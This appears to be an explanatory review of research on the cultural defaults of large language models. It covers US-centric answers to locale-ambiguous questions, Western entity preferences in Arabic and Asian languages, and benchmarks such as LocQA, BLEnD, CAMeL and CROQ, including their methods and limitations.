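# Western-centric defaults in large language models and their effects on users outside North America and Europe

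## What a cultural default is and whom it concerns

The *cultural default* of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is the country or culture it assumes when the prompt names none. For example, to answer "What is the emergency phone number?", the model has to assume a country, because the number is 911 in the United States and Mexico but 112 in Spain. Models often default to the United States, or to the West more generally, both in plain facts like this one and in the names, dishes, settings and moral views they produce.

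People often leave out the country when they talk because both speakers usually know where they are, but a model may have only the words of the prompt. The language of the question helps a little, but Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Location Not Found* that French alone is an official language of 29 countries. Researchers use *locale* to mean a country or region with its own laws, units, dates and customs. A *locale-ambiguous question* is one whose correct answer depends on a country that it does not name. A model can hedge by asking where the user is or by listing answers for several countries. No reply covers every country, so the countries a model chooses to list are also evidence of its default.

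A default is not an error in itself. An American who asks for the emergency number and is told 911 has the right answer, and will probably never notice that the model assumed a country. A user in Spain who gets the same reply has the wrong number, and will notice only if they already know enough to recognize the mistake.

### Ignorance and stereotyping

A model can also fail a user because it lacks a local fact. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests everyday knowledge about 16 countries and regions. It asked GPT-4, the strongest model in its comparison, for the most famous basketball player in Azerbaijan. GPT-4 made up the name "Ruslan Cfrov", which belongs to no famous player. The question named Azerbaijan, so the model did not have to infer the country.

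*Stereotyping* is a separate error, in which the model's answer reflects the culture but reduces it to a few fixed traits. GPT-4 kept answering "Seblak", one of the best-known dishes of West Java, a province of Indonesia, to different questions about food there. Myung and colleagues had people sort the model's wrong answers by type, and for Ethiopia 48% of the answers were stereotyped. Stories that models write about named countries can also be stereotyped. A remedy for one error may not help with the other and may even make it worse. For example, adding "in West Java" to a question about food avoids the default but may produce the answer "Seblak" whatever the question is.

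The same sorting found a mistake that falls between these types. Asked about North Korea, GPT-4 mostly answered from a South Korean perspective, and 18% of its answers used words that only South Koreans use. Asked about Azerbaijan, it often described other countries in the Caucasus and sometimes replied in Turkish. So a model may answer for the wrong country even when the question names the right one. In these cases, it substituted a neighboring country with more text to learn from, or a related language, rather than anything Western.

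### Knowledge tests and default tests

BLEnD is a *knowledge test*, which names the country and checks whether the model answers correctly. To build it, Myung and colleagues asked native speakers to write questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers removed questions that could apply to only one country, which left 500 templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They then replaced "your country" with the name of each country. Usually five people from each place answered every question, and a model scores a point if its answer matches any of theirs. In 2024 the models averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic.

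Scores are higher now, but they still vary widely by language and place. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), an open competition, extended BLEnD to 33 language-place pairs. The baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer questions, with 85.2% for Singapore in English and 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic. The winning team's system, which combined the newer GPT-5.2 with a searchable store of regional information, also averaged 59.5%.

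These numbers need careful interpretation. The organizers based their main comparison on the new questions because developers may have trained recent models on the old ones, and some entries had scored a suspicious 100% on the old questions about China. The scoring also relies on matching words, so it undercounts correct answers in languages with many word forms. For Persian, human raters gave one team's system 18 points more than the automatic scorer did. Part of the gap between countries also comes from the language of the questions. GPT-4.1 scored 43.4% on Morocco when the questions were in English, 12 points higher than in Arabic.

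None of this shows what GPT-4.1 would assume if the question didn't mention Morocco. A *default test* checks this by asking the question without naming a country and seeing which country the answer fits. Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish what a model can answer from what it assumes, and argue that naming the country in the prompt removes the ambiguity they want to study. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) makes a related criticism of BLEnD and calls for testing what a model answers without such help.

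BLEnD's multiple-choice version comes a little closer to testing defaults, because the wrong options are answers that people in other countries gave. A model that leaned heavily toward American answers would pick them even when the question was about Sweden or Sri Lanka. GPT-4.1 mostly avoided this, choosing the right option 92.7% of the time. That is much better than its short-answer score, partly because recognizing an answer is easier than producing one. The result suggests that a model can often tell one country's customs from another's when the question names the country, though it may still give American answers when no country is named.

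Tests for cultural defaults lack an ordinary answer key. When a question in Spanish asks for the emergency number, "911" is right for Mexico and wrong for Spain, so a single reply proves very little. Researchers have to ask many such questions, as Mor-Lan and colleagues do with LocQA, their set of questions about laws, dates and measurements, and then check whether one country's answers come up more often than chance would explain.

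### What "Western" covers

In this research, "Western" usually refers to North America and Western Europe, but many studies measure something narrower. Mor-Lan and colleagues worry that fluent answers in other languages may be translations of "Western norms", but their main measure counts only answers that fit the United States. Such a result is better called a "US default", since it doesn't directly show whether a model favors Germany over Ghana.

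The narrower term also makes it easier to see that these defaults can disadvantage Europeans. In one example from *Location Not Found*, a model asked in Spanish for the national emergency number replied only with 911, which is the wrong number for a user in Barcelona. Models' knowledge of Europe is also uneven. In the 2026 competition, GPT-4.1 scored 78.6% on France in French, but 46% on the Basque Country in Basque and 41% on Ireland in Irish. The Irish score rose to 60% in English, so much of that shortfall again comes from the language.

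### Users and languages online

Most users live outside the country that models most often default to. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The tracking firm Sensor Tower estimates that almost 90% of weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, as reported in The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. OpenAI's chief executive puts the number of weekly users in India at 100 million, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*.

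The 90% includes Europeans, so it overstates the number of users outside both North America and Europe. Microsoft's estimates for AI use in general give a better idea. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on those estimates, reports that an estimated 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used AI in the second quarter of 2026, with 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South (loosely, most of Africa, Asia and Latin America). These figures imply that about two-thirds of working-age users are in the South. The share outside North America and Europe is probably somewhat higher, because the North usually includes Japan, South Korea and Australia.

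People in poor countries are still much less likely to use these systems. In May 2025, ChatGPT had nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Most use outside the rich world comes from middle-income countries. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) attributes more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 to them, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. Many people cannot yet get online, and *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, puts internet use in Africa at 36%.

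Sources differ on whether the gap in AI use between the North and the South is closing. OpenAI reports that countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania are catching up in ChatGPT messages per person. Microsoft (2026) found that 27.5% of working-age people in the North and 15.4% in the South used AI in the first quarter of the year, a gap of 12.1 percentage points that grew slightly to 12.6 in the second quarter. Both findings can be true, since OpenAI counts messages to a single product and Microsoft counts people. Use in the South is rising on either measure.

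The mix of languages on the web is very different from the mix that users speak. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026. Languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are heavily underrepresented, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers.

### How developers make a model

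That imbalance carries over into models because they learn from text, much of it from the web. In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a passage, one word or piece of a word at a time. Given "The emergency phone number is", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training adjusts the model so that the continuations found in real text become more probable. If 911 follows such phrases more often than 112 does, the model will tend to give 911 a higher probability, even if nobody chose to favor the United States.

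Training text can be even more skewed toward English than the web. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that where developers have released or described their data, it is often at least 90% English. They cite GPT-3 (2020) and Llama 3 (2024) as examples, and add that some newer models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, also learn from a great deal of Chinese text. People in Nigeria, India and Singapore write in English too, so the 90% figure only partly explains a US default.

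A model that has gone through only this first stage is a *base model*. It continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, as a quiz would. Developers turn it into an assistant through *post-training*. This usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns from example questions paired with good answers. Then people, or other models, typically compare several answers to the same question, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Whoever writes the examples and judges the answers helps determine what counts as a helpful reply, including whether it should assume one country, list several or ask the user.

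Developers also use post-training to correct behavior they dislike, and Biderman and colleagues complain that the field relies on such repairs instead of asking how the behavior arose. Their example is a fix that involved no retraining. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", so the company quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to what users had typed. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model's own default.

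Some developers publish the base model alongside the finished assistant. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared such pairs, including versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, to see how strongly the models favor American answers before and after post-training.

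## Questions whose answer depends on the country

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual knowledge test, counts a question's answer as dependent on the country if people in several regions could plausibly ask the question in the same words but the right answers would differ because local rules do. Questions about legal ages, tax thresholds, speed limits and school grading qualify. "What is the capital of Peru?" does not, since the answer is Lima wherever the user lives.

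Mor-Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Research, built their default test, LocQA, entirely from locale-ambiguous questions.

### How LocQA works

LocQA has 44 questions, such as "What is the retirement age?", "What is the national currency?" and "What is the shape of a stop sign?" The researchers looked for questions with definite answers that seldom change. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of the language. A second annotator checked each translation and answer. This produced 2,156 answers across 49 locales. "Not applicable" can be a correct answer, for example to a question about the prime minister of a country that has never had one.

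Each of the 49 locales pairs a language with a country. The United States appears under both English and Spanish, and Canada and Switzerland also appear twice, so the test covers 46 countries.

The translations had to avoid revealing the country. In Hebrew, for example, annotators used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", which refers only to Israel's. The language of the question is therefore the only clue to the country, and it narrows the options more in some languages than in others. Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese each have one country in the test, while Spanish has 20. LocQA leaves out Arabic, Bengali, Vietnamese and every language native to sub-Saharan Africa, so it provides little evidence about the languages with the least text online.

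The researchers gave 32 models each question with no instructions and collected one reply per question in each language. A *model judge*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then recorded which of the known answers each reply presented as correct. The researchers checked 80 judgments by hand and agreed with 92% of them. They also repeated the scoring with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the two judges' scores for US bias had a correlation of 0.99. The choice of judge probably matters little here, although both judges could make the same mistakes.

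### Measuring the US default

A model that gives the American answer to a question in Indonesian isn't necessarily assuming the United States. The legal drinking age is 21 in both countries, so "21" is also the right answer for Indonesia. LocQA's *Global Bias* score allows for such coincidences by subtracting them:

Global Bias = share of replies that include the US answer − share of local answers that match the US answer

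The second term is what the researchers would expect from a model that picked one of the language's countries at random and answered for it. They calculate the score for each of the 11 non-English languages and average the results, so Italian counts as much as Spanish.

For example, suppose a test in Portuguese has four questions and covers Brazil and Portugal, so it has eight local answers. The US answer is also right for Brazil on one question and for Portugal on another, which is 2 of the 8 cases. If a model gives the US answer to 2 of the 4 questions, its Global Bias is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

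The same example shows a weakness in the measure. A model that answered every question for both Brazil and Portugal, and never mentioned the United States, would also score 0.25. Its lists would still include the US answer twice, because that answer is correct once for Brazil and once for Portugal. The formula compares a reply that may contain several answers with a random choice of one. In languages with more than one country, models that list many answers can therefore score above zero without favoring the United States. This can't happen in Japanese or Hindi, where the test has only one country.

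### Results by model and subject

The average Global Bias across the 32 models was 0.24. The US answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with an expected 26%. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, a small open model from the United Arab Emirates, to 0.42 for xAI's Grok 4. Nearly all the models showed a clear US default, including Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Finished assistants scored higher than the base models they came from.

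A low score can also mean that a model gave few definite answers. In 18.2% of the assistants' replies, the judge found none of the answers on its list, with rates ranging from 5% to 51% across models. These replies lower the Global Bias score, whether the model refused, went off topic or sensibly declined to guess. When Mor-Lan and colleagues excluded them, the models' ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

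The subject of the question made a large difference:

| Subject | Replies with the US answer | Expected | Global Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 40.6% | 10.3% | 0.30 |
| Language | 68.8% | 45.5% | 0.23 |
| Holidays and calendar | 66.6% | 47.2% | 0.19 |
| Leisure and culture | 38.2% | 31.1% | 0.07 |
| Law | 58.9% | 53.8% | 0.05 |

"State and country" is the largest group, with more than half of the questions, and covers topics such as currency, emergency numbers, school and elections. Its correct answers also match the American ones least often, so it has the highest possible Global Bias score. In law, the US answer is right more than half the time, so Global Bias could not exceed 0.46. These limits don't fully explain the low scores, because law and leisure both reached only about a tenth of their possible maximum, while the other three subjects reached between a third and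 somewhat over two-fifths.

Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that models do not default to the US on questions about leisure and culture. This is a broad conclusion to draw from three questions, which ask whether the national soccer team has won the World Cup, how many children the average family has and when people retire. None is about food, music or stories. The law group also has only three questions, on jaywalking, paid vacation and pepper spray, so its low score may not hold for legal questions in general.

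### Types of US-centered answer

The researchers sorted the replies by how they included the US answer, and the most common type also contained the correct local answer. A Global Bias of 0.24 therefore does not mean that a quarter of the replies were wrong.

In the type of reply the researchers call "intrusion", which made up 17.5% of replies on average, the model gives the local answer and adds the American one. When asked in Korean for "my international phone code", one model replied that it depended on the location and listed +82 for Korea, +1 for the United States and Canada, and +81 for Japan. The researchers consider the American code gratuitous. That seems a little harsh, since people in the United States also write in Korean. Still, the reply listed only a few of the world's countries, and the United States was one of them.

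Another 8.7% of replies gave the US answer when others were equally valid for the language. One example is the "911" reply to the Spanish question about the emergency number. Many people in the United States speak Spanish, so that answer is right for some of the people who might ask.

In 6.5% of replies, the US answer replaced the local one altogether, which the researchers call "erasure". One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, answered that the United States Constitution was signed on September 17, 1787, although the US was not among the seven French-speaking countries in the test.

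The rarest type, at 1.4%, used the United States as a point of comparison. When asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model explained the Spanish system and then compared it with English. Removing these four types from the 50% of replies with a US answer leaves about 16%, in which the American answer was correct, as with the Indonesian drinking age.

Adding the US answer is a milder fault than substituting it because the user still gets what they need. Someone in Seoul can quickly find +82 in a list of country codes, but someone in Mali who asks when the constitution was written and gets only the US date, 1787, doesn't learn the date for Mali.

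The harm a wrong answer does also depends on whether the user can tell which country it is for. The reply about the 1787 constitution names the United States, so a reader in Mali will notice the mistake. "911" alone does not name a country, so it may do more harm in Spain than the constitution reply does anywhere. Chatbots for people in distress have the same problem. Most gave American emergency numbers when testers did not state a location, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*.

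### Countries that share a language

A model can avoid the United States and still serve one country much better than its neighbors. LocQA's other score, *Regional Bias*, measures this within each language:

Regional Bias of a country = its share of the matches in the model's replies ÷ its share of the matches in the answer key

An answer that several countries share, such as "peso", counts for all of them. A score of 1 means a country gets its fair share. A higher score means the model favors the country, and a lower score means the model neglects it.

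Suppose a model answers ten questions in Portuguese, and Brazil and Portugal have different answers to all ten. Each country should get half the matches. If the replies contain Brazil's answer eight times and Portugal's four times, Brazil has two-thirds of the matches and scores 1.33, while Portugal has one-third and scores 0.67. The researchers rate the model as a whole by the average distance of these scores from 1, which is 0.33 here.

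In Spanish, the models favored the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and neglected Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favored France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they favored the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. New Zealand and Australia are rich Western countries, so the models do not simply favor the West over everyone else.

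Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute much of this to population, and describe models as "demographic probability engines". They plotted each country's average score against the number of people there who speak the language, and found that a tenfold increase in speakers, such as from 5 million to 50 million, adds about 0.19 to the score. The advantage of large countries therefore grows slowly with the number of speakers.

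The researchers' label somewhat overstates the result, because the number of speakers accounts for only 41% of the variation between countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more inhabitants than France and tens of millions of French speakers, yet it is among the countries at a disadvantage. The amount of text each country puts online may also matter, but LocQA did not test this.

The leisure and culture questions had by far the most uneven scores, with an average distance from 1 of 0.69, compared with 0.23 for questions about the state. So the subject where models seemed not to default to the US is also the one where they most strongly favored some countries over others that share their language. This result is again based on three questions.

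### When the prompt states the country

If a model gives American answers only because it doesn't know where the user is, stating the country should fix the problem. The researchers repeated the test with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" and calculated the share of each model's remaining mistakes in which it gave the US answer.

That share tended to be higher in more accurate models. The correlation was 0.49 across all the models and 0.64 among those that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly. Mor-Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't default to the US only because they lack knowledge. As models improve, their random mistakes disappear faster than the mistakes that come from defaulting to the US.

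The American share of a model's mistakes can rise even as the model gives fewer American answers to people who have named another country. Suppose one model gets 30 questions in 100 wrong and a tenth of its mistakes are American, while a stronger model gets 10 wrong and a fifth of its mistakes are American. The share has doubled, but the number of American mistakes has fallen from three to two. The judge's instructions may also inflate the share a little, because they required counting the US answer as present even when a reply mentioned it only for comparison.

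A model that ignores the country in the prompt can also score well when it is tested on one country at a time. If it always says that the school year starts in September, it will be right about the United States and wrong about Australia, India and Japan. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) therefore asked each question twice, naming a different country each time. "Which agency releases census numbers?", for instance, has a different answer in each country. To pass, a model had to rate each country's own answer above the other's when the prompt named that country.

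Small models mostly failed. A model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) passed on 6% of 1,700 pairs, and one with 3 billion passed on 21%. Mukherjee and colleagues had trained both on news articles without country labels, so the labels in the prompts were unfamiliar. Both models are also far smaller than those behind popular chatbots. Still, the results show that a model needs to learn to use a stated country, and that larger models do better.

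### Questions in English and Chinese

Global Bias leaves out questions in English, so it doesn't measure how chatbots answer the many people in Nigeria, India or the Philippines who write to them in English. The newest models tested in LocQA were GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and developers have released others since. Two studies partly fill both gaps, but they used different questions and their figures are not directly comparable with LocQA's.

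Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about law and government, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and in Chinese. Four of the models, including GPT-5.4, came from American developers and three came from Chinese developers. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 replies and recorded which country's rules each one mainly used. A second annotator relabeled 150 replies and agreed with the first on 83%.

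With no further instructions, about 24% of the replies in English used American rules, while most of the others compared several countries or stayed general. About half of the replies in Chinese used China's rules, and about 1% used American ones. When told to give a single best answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of the English replies and Chinese rules in 53.3% of the Chinese ones. All seven models leaned the same way, regardless of which country their developers came from.

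This differs from LocQA, which found the US answer in half of all replies in other languages. Some of the difference comes from how the replies were counted. LocQA counts an American answer anywhere in a list, while Wang and Suresh put replies that cover several countries in a separate category. Chinese may also be a special case, because it has a vast amount of text, most of it about one country, which could easily outweigh the American material.

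The wording of the prompts probably contributed too. The researchers tried to remove local terms, but the Chinese version of "administrative reconsideration" is the name of a specific procedure in mainland Chinese law. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the language from that of the translation. Even so, the study is good evidence that the cultural default is not American in every language. A Chinese default also misleads some users, such as a Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance and gets the rules that apply in Beijing.

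Questions written for a test can make the problem look more common than it is in ordinary use. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions that people had asked chatbots in English. A model judge marked a reply as a failure if the question didn't point to a country and the reply treated American institutions, laws or dollar amounts as standard without saying so. For example, one user asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the reply listed the IRS, the Department of Agriculture and other American agencies.

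GPT-5.4 failed on 4.9% of factual questions and on 3.0% of those that called for advice or analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on about 10% of each kind, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on about 14%. These rates are low partly because most questions people ask don't depend on the country. They are also rough, because the two people who labeled a sample to check the judge often disagreed about what counted as a US default. Their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose only to 0.40 after they discussed their differences.

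Letting the models search the web did not reliably help. Gemini's failure rate fell to about 9%, but Claude's doubled to about 21%, and GPT-5.4's rose to 8.0% on factual questions and 10.2% on the rest. GPT's rate may have risen because the model was told that the user was in the United States. *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that the model received a line saying this when the web tool was on, although the developer did not know where the users were. OpenAI has not confirmed this in the post, and Ceron and colleagues do not say whether their tests included such a line.

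## Names, food and places the models prefer

To find cultural defaults in choices such as a character's name or a dinner dish, researchers look at which *cultural entities* a model favors. These are names, dishes, drinks, places and similar items associated with one culture. Researchers can't check such choices against an answer key for each country, as they can with a retirement age, because many answers are reasonable. Lasagna, for example, is a reasonable meal almost anywhere.

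### Arabic posts with a missing word

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this kind, called CAMeL. The title refers to a mistake that models made when completing Arabic sentences. In the Arab world, going for a drink often means coffee or tea, but models suggested alcohol even when the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer. The mention of prayer is a strong clue to the culture, so a model that suggests beer has failed to use the information it had, not just guessed without any.

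CAMeL has 628 prompts, each adapted from a post on Twitter (now X) by replacing one entity with a blank. In 250 of them, the rest of the post points to Arab culture, so only an Arab entity fits. In one, the writer boasts about their "Arab cooking skills" and says what they made that day. The other 378 prompts are neutral, such as a complaint about the worst thing the writer has ever eaten, which could be a dish from anywhere.

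The researchers also collected 20,368 Arab and Western entities to put in the blanks, covering people's names, food, drinks, clothing, cities, authors, places of worship and sports clubs. Most came from Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, and the rest from web pages. Two native Arabic speakers sorted the entities from web pages by culture, counting Europe and North America as Western. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.93 out of 1.

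### The Cultural Bias Score

The main measure uses the probabilities that a model assigns to different continuations, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The researchers pair each Arab entity with each Western entity of the same type and check which one the model finds likelier in the blank. The *Cultural Bias Score* is the share of pairings that the Western entity wins:

Cultural Bias Score = pairings in which the Western entity is likelier ÷ all pairings

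In symbols, for a prompt t, N Arab entities a and M Western entities b:

CBS = 1/(N × M) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[P(bⱼ | t) > P(aᵢ | t)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the Western entity has the higher probability and 0 otherwise. The researchers average this value over all prompts for each entity type, then over the types.

Suppose the blank should be filled with a dish, and the lists contain two Arab dishes and three Western ones, which makes six pairings. A model gives shawarma a probability of 20%, mansaf 1%, lasagna 5%, spaghetti 3% and goulash 2%. The Western dish is more probable in the three pairings with mansaf and less probable in the three with shawarma, so the score is 50%.

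The ideal score depends on the prompt. On a neutral prompt, 50% means the model has no overall preference, and a higher score means it favors Western entities. On a prompt that calls for an Arab entity, the ideal is close to 0%, because the model should almost never prefer the Western one.

The score ignores the size of the differences in probability. In the example, the model is twice as likely to write "shawarma" as all the Western dishes combined, yet it gets the same score as a model with no preference. The score also depends on which entities are on the lists. CAMeL has 11,436 Western cities and 1,061 Arab ones, and a long list is likely to include many small towns that rarely appear in a model's training data. So a score of 50% indicates no preference only if the entities on the two lists are about equally common in that data.

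### Results in Arabic

The 16 models in the study ranged from mBERT, released in the late 2010s, to GPT-4 and Aya, and developers have since replaced nearly all of them. The models averaged between 40% and 65% on the prompts that called for an Arab entity and scored about the same on the neutral prompts, so they made very little use of the clues to Arab culture.

Naous and colleagues also write that current models default to Western culture in neutral contexts. Their scores clearly show that the models failed to adapt to an Arab context, but they are weaker evidence for a Western default. The average scores in neutral contexts were between 40% and 60%, on both sides of the 50% that would mean no preference. The researchers acknowledge that the right default for a neutral prompt is debatable, since an Arabic speaker living abroad may prefer answers that fit the country they live in.

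Models trained only on Arabic text usually favored Western entities less than multilingual models did, but still far too often. One likely reason is that much Arabic text, including Wikipedia articles, is about Western subjects. Putting the word "Arab" in front of the prompt made little difference. Adding a few Arab entities as examples reduced the preference for Western ones in most models, which suggests that the models could pick up the pattern from examples.

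### Results in nine Asian languages

In *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. With the help of native speakers, they collected 19,530 entities and 2,173 posts with blanks. In one Korean post, the writer names something they must try when they go to Korea. In a neutral post, the writer says only what they are definitely eating today.

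Camellia tested Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Aya Expanse and Gemma 3, which anyone can download. On posts that called for a local entity, most scores were between 30% and 40%, compared with the 0% to 5% the researchers expected from a model that understood the context. These scores look better than CAMeL's but aren't directly comparable with them. When a model splits a name into several pieces, CAMeL averages the pieces' probabilities, while Camellia multiplies them, which puts long names at a disadvantage.

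Scores on the neutral posts were only slightly higher, so the models made little use of the clues, as in Arabic. The neutral scores also suggest that the default in these languages isn't Western. If they were only slightly above 30–40%, most were below 50%, so the models leaned a little toward local entities when nothing in the post called for them.

The models favored Western entities more often when the researchers translated the same posts into English. Scores on posts that called for an Asian entity rose to between 40% and 70%, so the models often rated a Western dish or author as more likely even when the post was about Korea or India. A person in Mumbai who writes to a chatbot in English may therefore get more Western suggestions than one who writes in Marathi.

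Scores differed widely between types of entity, which the averages don't show. Some scores for food in Chinese and Urdu were near 5%, about as good as the test allows, while some for authors in Vietnamese and Japanese reached nearly 75%. The Vietnamese result may reflect the test as much as the models, because the list has 24 Vietnamese authors and 370 Western ones. There are 260 Japanese authors, so a short list can't explain the Japanese score.

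Scores also varied by developer. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best on Chinese, Japanese and Korean, while Llama, from the American company Meta, did better than Qwen on Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese. Each model was stronger in the languages whose script makes up more of its vocabulary, the set of word pieces it works with. This probably reflects how much text in each language the developers used.

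### Recognizing and judging entities

A model may rank Western entities higher because it recognizes them more reliably. CAMeL tested this by having models find the names of people and places in Arabic sentences. Most did better with Western names, by about 5 points for people and up to 20 for places on a 100-point scale. The models also wrongly rated a sentence as negative more often when it contained an Arab entity, although the rest of the sentence was the same.

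These results did not hold for Asian languages. In Camellia, the models were generally better at extracting Asian entities from a paragraph than Western ones, but Llama and Qwen did worse with the local entities in Vietnamese and Urdu. Llama and Gemma tended to link Western entities with negative sentiment, and Qwen often linked Asian ones with positive sentiment. The languages and models both differ from CAMeL's, so it is unclear which explains the change. A model can recognize local entities well and still rank Western ones too high when it fills in a blank.

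### Dinner, books and music in short texts

*MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had seven models write short texts in 13 languages about everyday scenes, rather than fill in blanks, which people rarely ask a chatbot to do. The prompts, such as "Write a short text (around 50 words) about a person having dinner," covered food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transportation. Each model wrote 500 texts for each prompt. Another model then picked out the cultural entities in the texts, and the researchers looked up each entity's country of origin in Wikidata.

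When the prompt named no country, the entities tended to come from the country where the text's language is spoken, or from China, Italy or the United States. For a small Llama 3 model, for example, 8.9% of the entities in the Japanese texts were Japanese, and 5.6% of those in the Turkish texts were Turkish. In the Hindi texts, 4.4% were Indian and 3.2% were American. These shares are low partly because many entities, such as "science fiction", have no country of origin.

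In English, the same model produced about ten times as many Italian entities as American ones, at 3.8% and 0.4%. However, the method would count spaghetti as Italian even in a story set in Chicago. Tracing entities to their country of origin can therefore hide a US default, because Americans eat, read and listen to many things from elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the pattern is more complex than a general bias toward Western culture. Their results also include a stereotype about the United States, similar to the "Seblak" answers about West Java. When asked in English for a text about an American reading their favorite book, one model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts.

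### Questions that leave the place open

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a Western default. Its test, CROQ, has 1,320 questions about culture, on subjects from religion and food to politics and the economy. Each question tells the model to choose a place, as in "What values shape family life in region/place? Be brief. Choose yourself the place."

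The researchers asked eight models every question in 24 languages and used a language model to record up to five places in each reply. They checked 264 of its judgments by hand, in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, and found about 98% correct.

In most cases, the models chose a place where the language of the question is official. Such places took between 43% and 78% of the references, depending on the model. Japan and the United States were the most common choices among the rest:

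| Model | Places where the language is official | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

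The last two columns leave out references to Japan in Japanese and to the United States in English. Japan leads for five models and the United States for two, and the two countries are tied for Gemini. Chinese models did not favor China in other languages. Qwen mentioned Japan more than four times as often as China.

The count leaves out English references to the United States, which could favor Japan, but Japan also leads in English. In the 10,560 English replies, the models referred to Japan 2,893 times and to the United States 2,028 times.

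Outside Japanese, the models referred to Japan only about five times per 100 replies, and outside English they referred to the United States about four times, so "obsessed" is still too strong a word for most languages. Japan's lead also comes largely from English, Chinese and Russian. Japan is ahead in 12 of the 23 languages other than Japanese, and the United States is ahead in the other 11, including Hindi, Bengali, Korean, Swahili, Hausa and Amharic.

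The places the models chose also depended on the subject. The United States came first for geography and the economy, and Japan was only third or fourth for politics and history. South Korea was third for media and entertainment but rarely came up for other subjects. The models seem to have picked places well known for each subject, although that alone doesn't explain why Japan leads on so many.

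### The language of the question

The strong preference for places where the language is spoken agrees with LocQA's low US scores for leisure and culture, and this finding is based on far more questions. LocQA's higher overall US score came largely from questions about practical facts such as currency and elections.

A local default can still neglect many of the people who speak a language. In French, 4,656 of the 5,956 references to places where French is official (78%) were to France, so France's advantage in LocQA extends to questions about culture. Brazil's share in Portuguese was similar, but most Portuguese speakers live there. Mexico's share in Spanish was 41%.

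Language is a weaker guide to the places models mention in English than in other languages. Only 31% of the English references were to places where English is official, the lowest share of any language in the test. The highest was 83%, in Assamese, a language of northeastern India. In languages with little text online, models also chose from a narrower range of countries and sometimes named none. In Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger, about three replies in ten contained no identifiable place.

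### Choosing a place and assuming one

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues present Japan's lead as contrary to earlier work on cultural bias. It is evidence against the view that models favor the West on every question. However, CROQ tells the model to choose a place, so it doesn't test which place the model assumes when it isn't told to choose one. A model that uses Japan to answer a question about etiquette has not assumed that the user lives there. The instruction may also lead models to pick striking examples.

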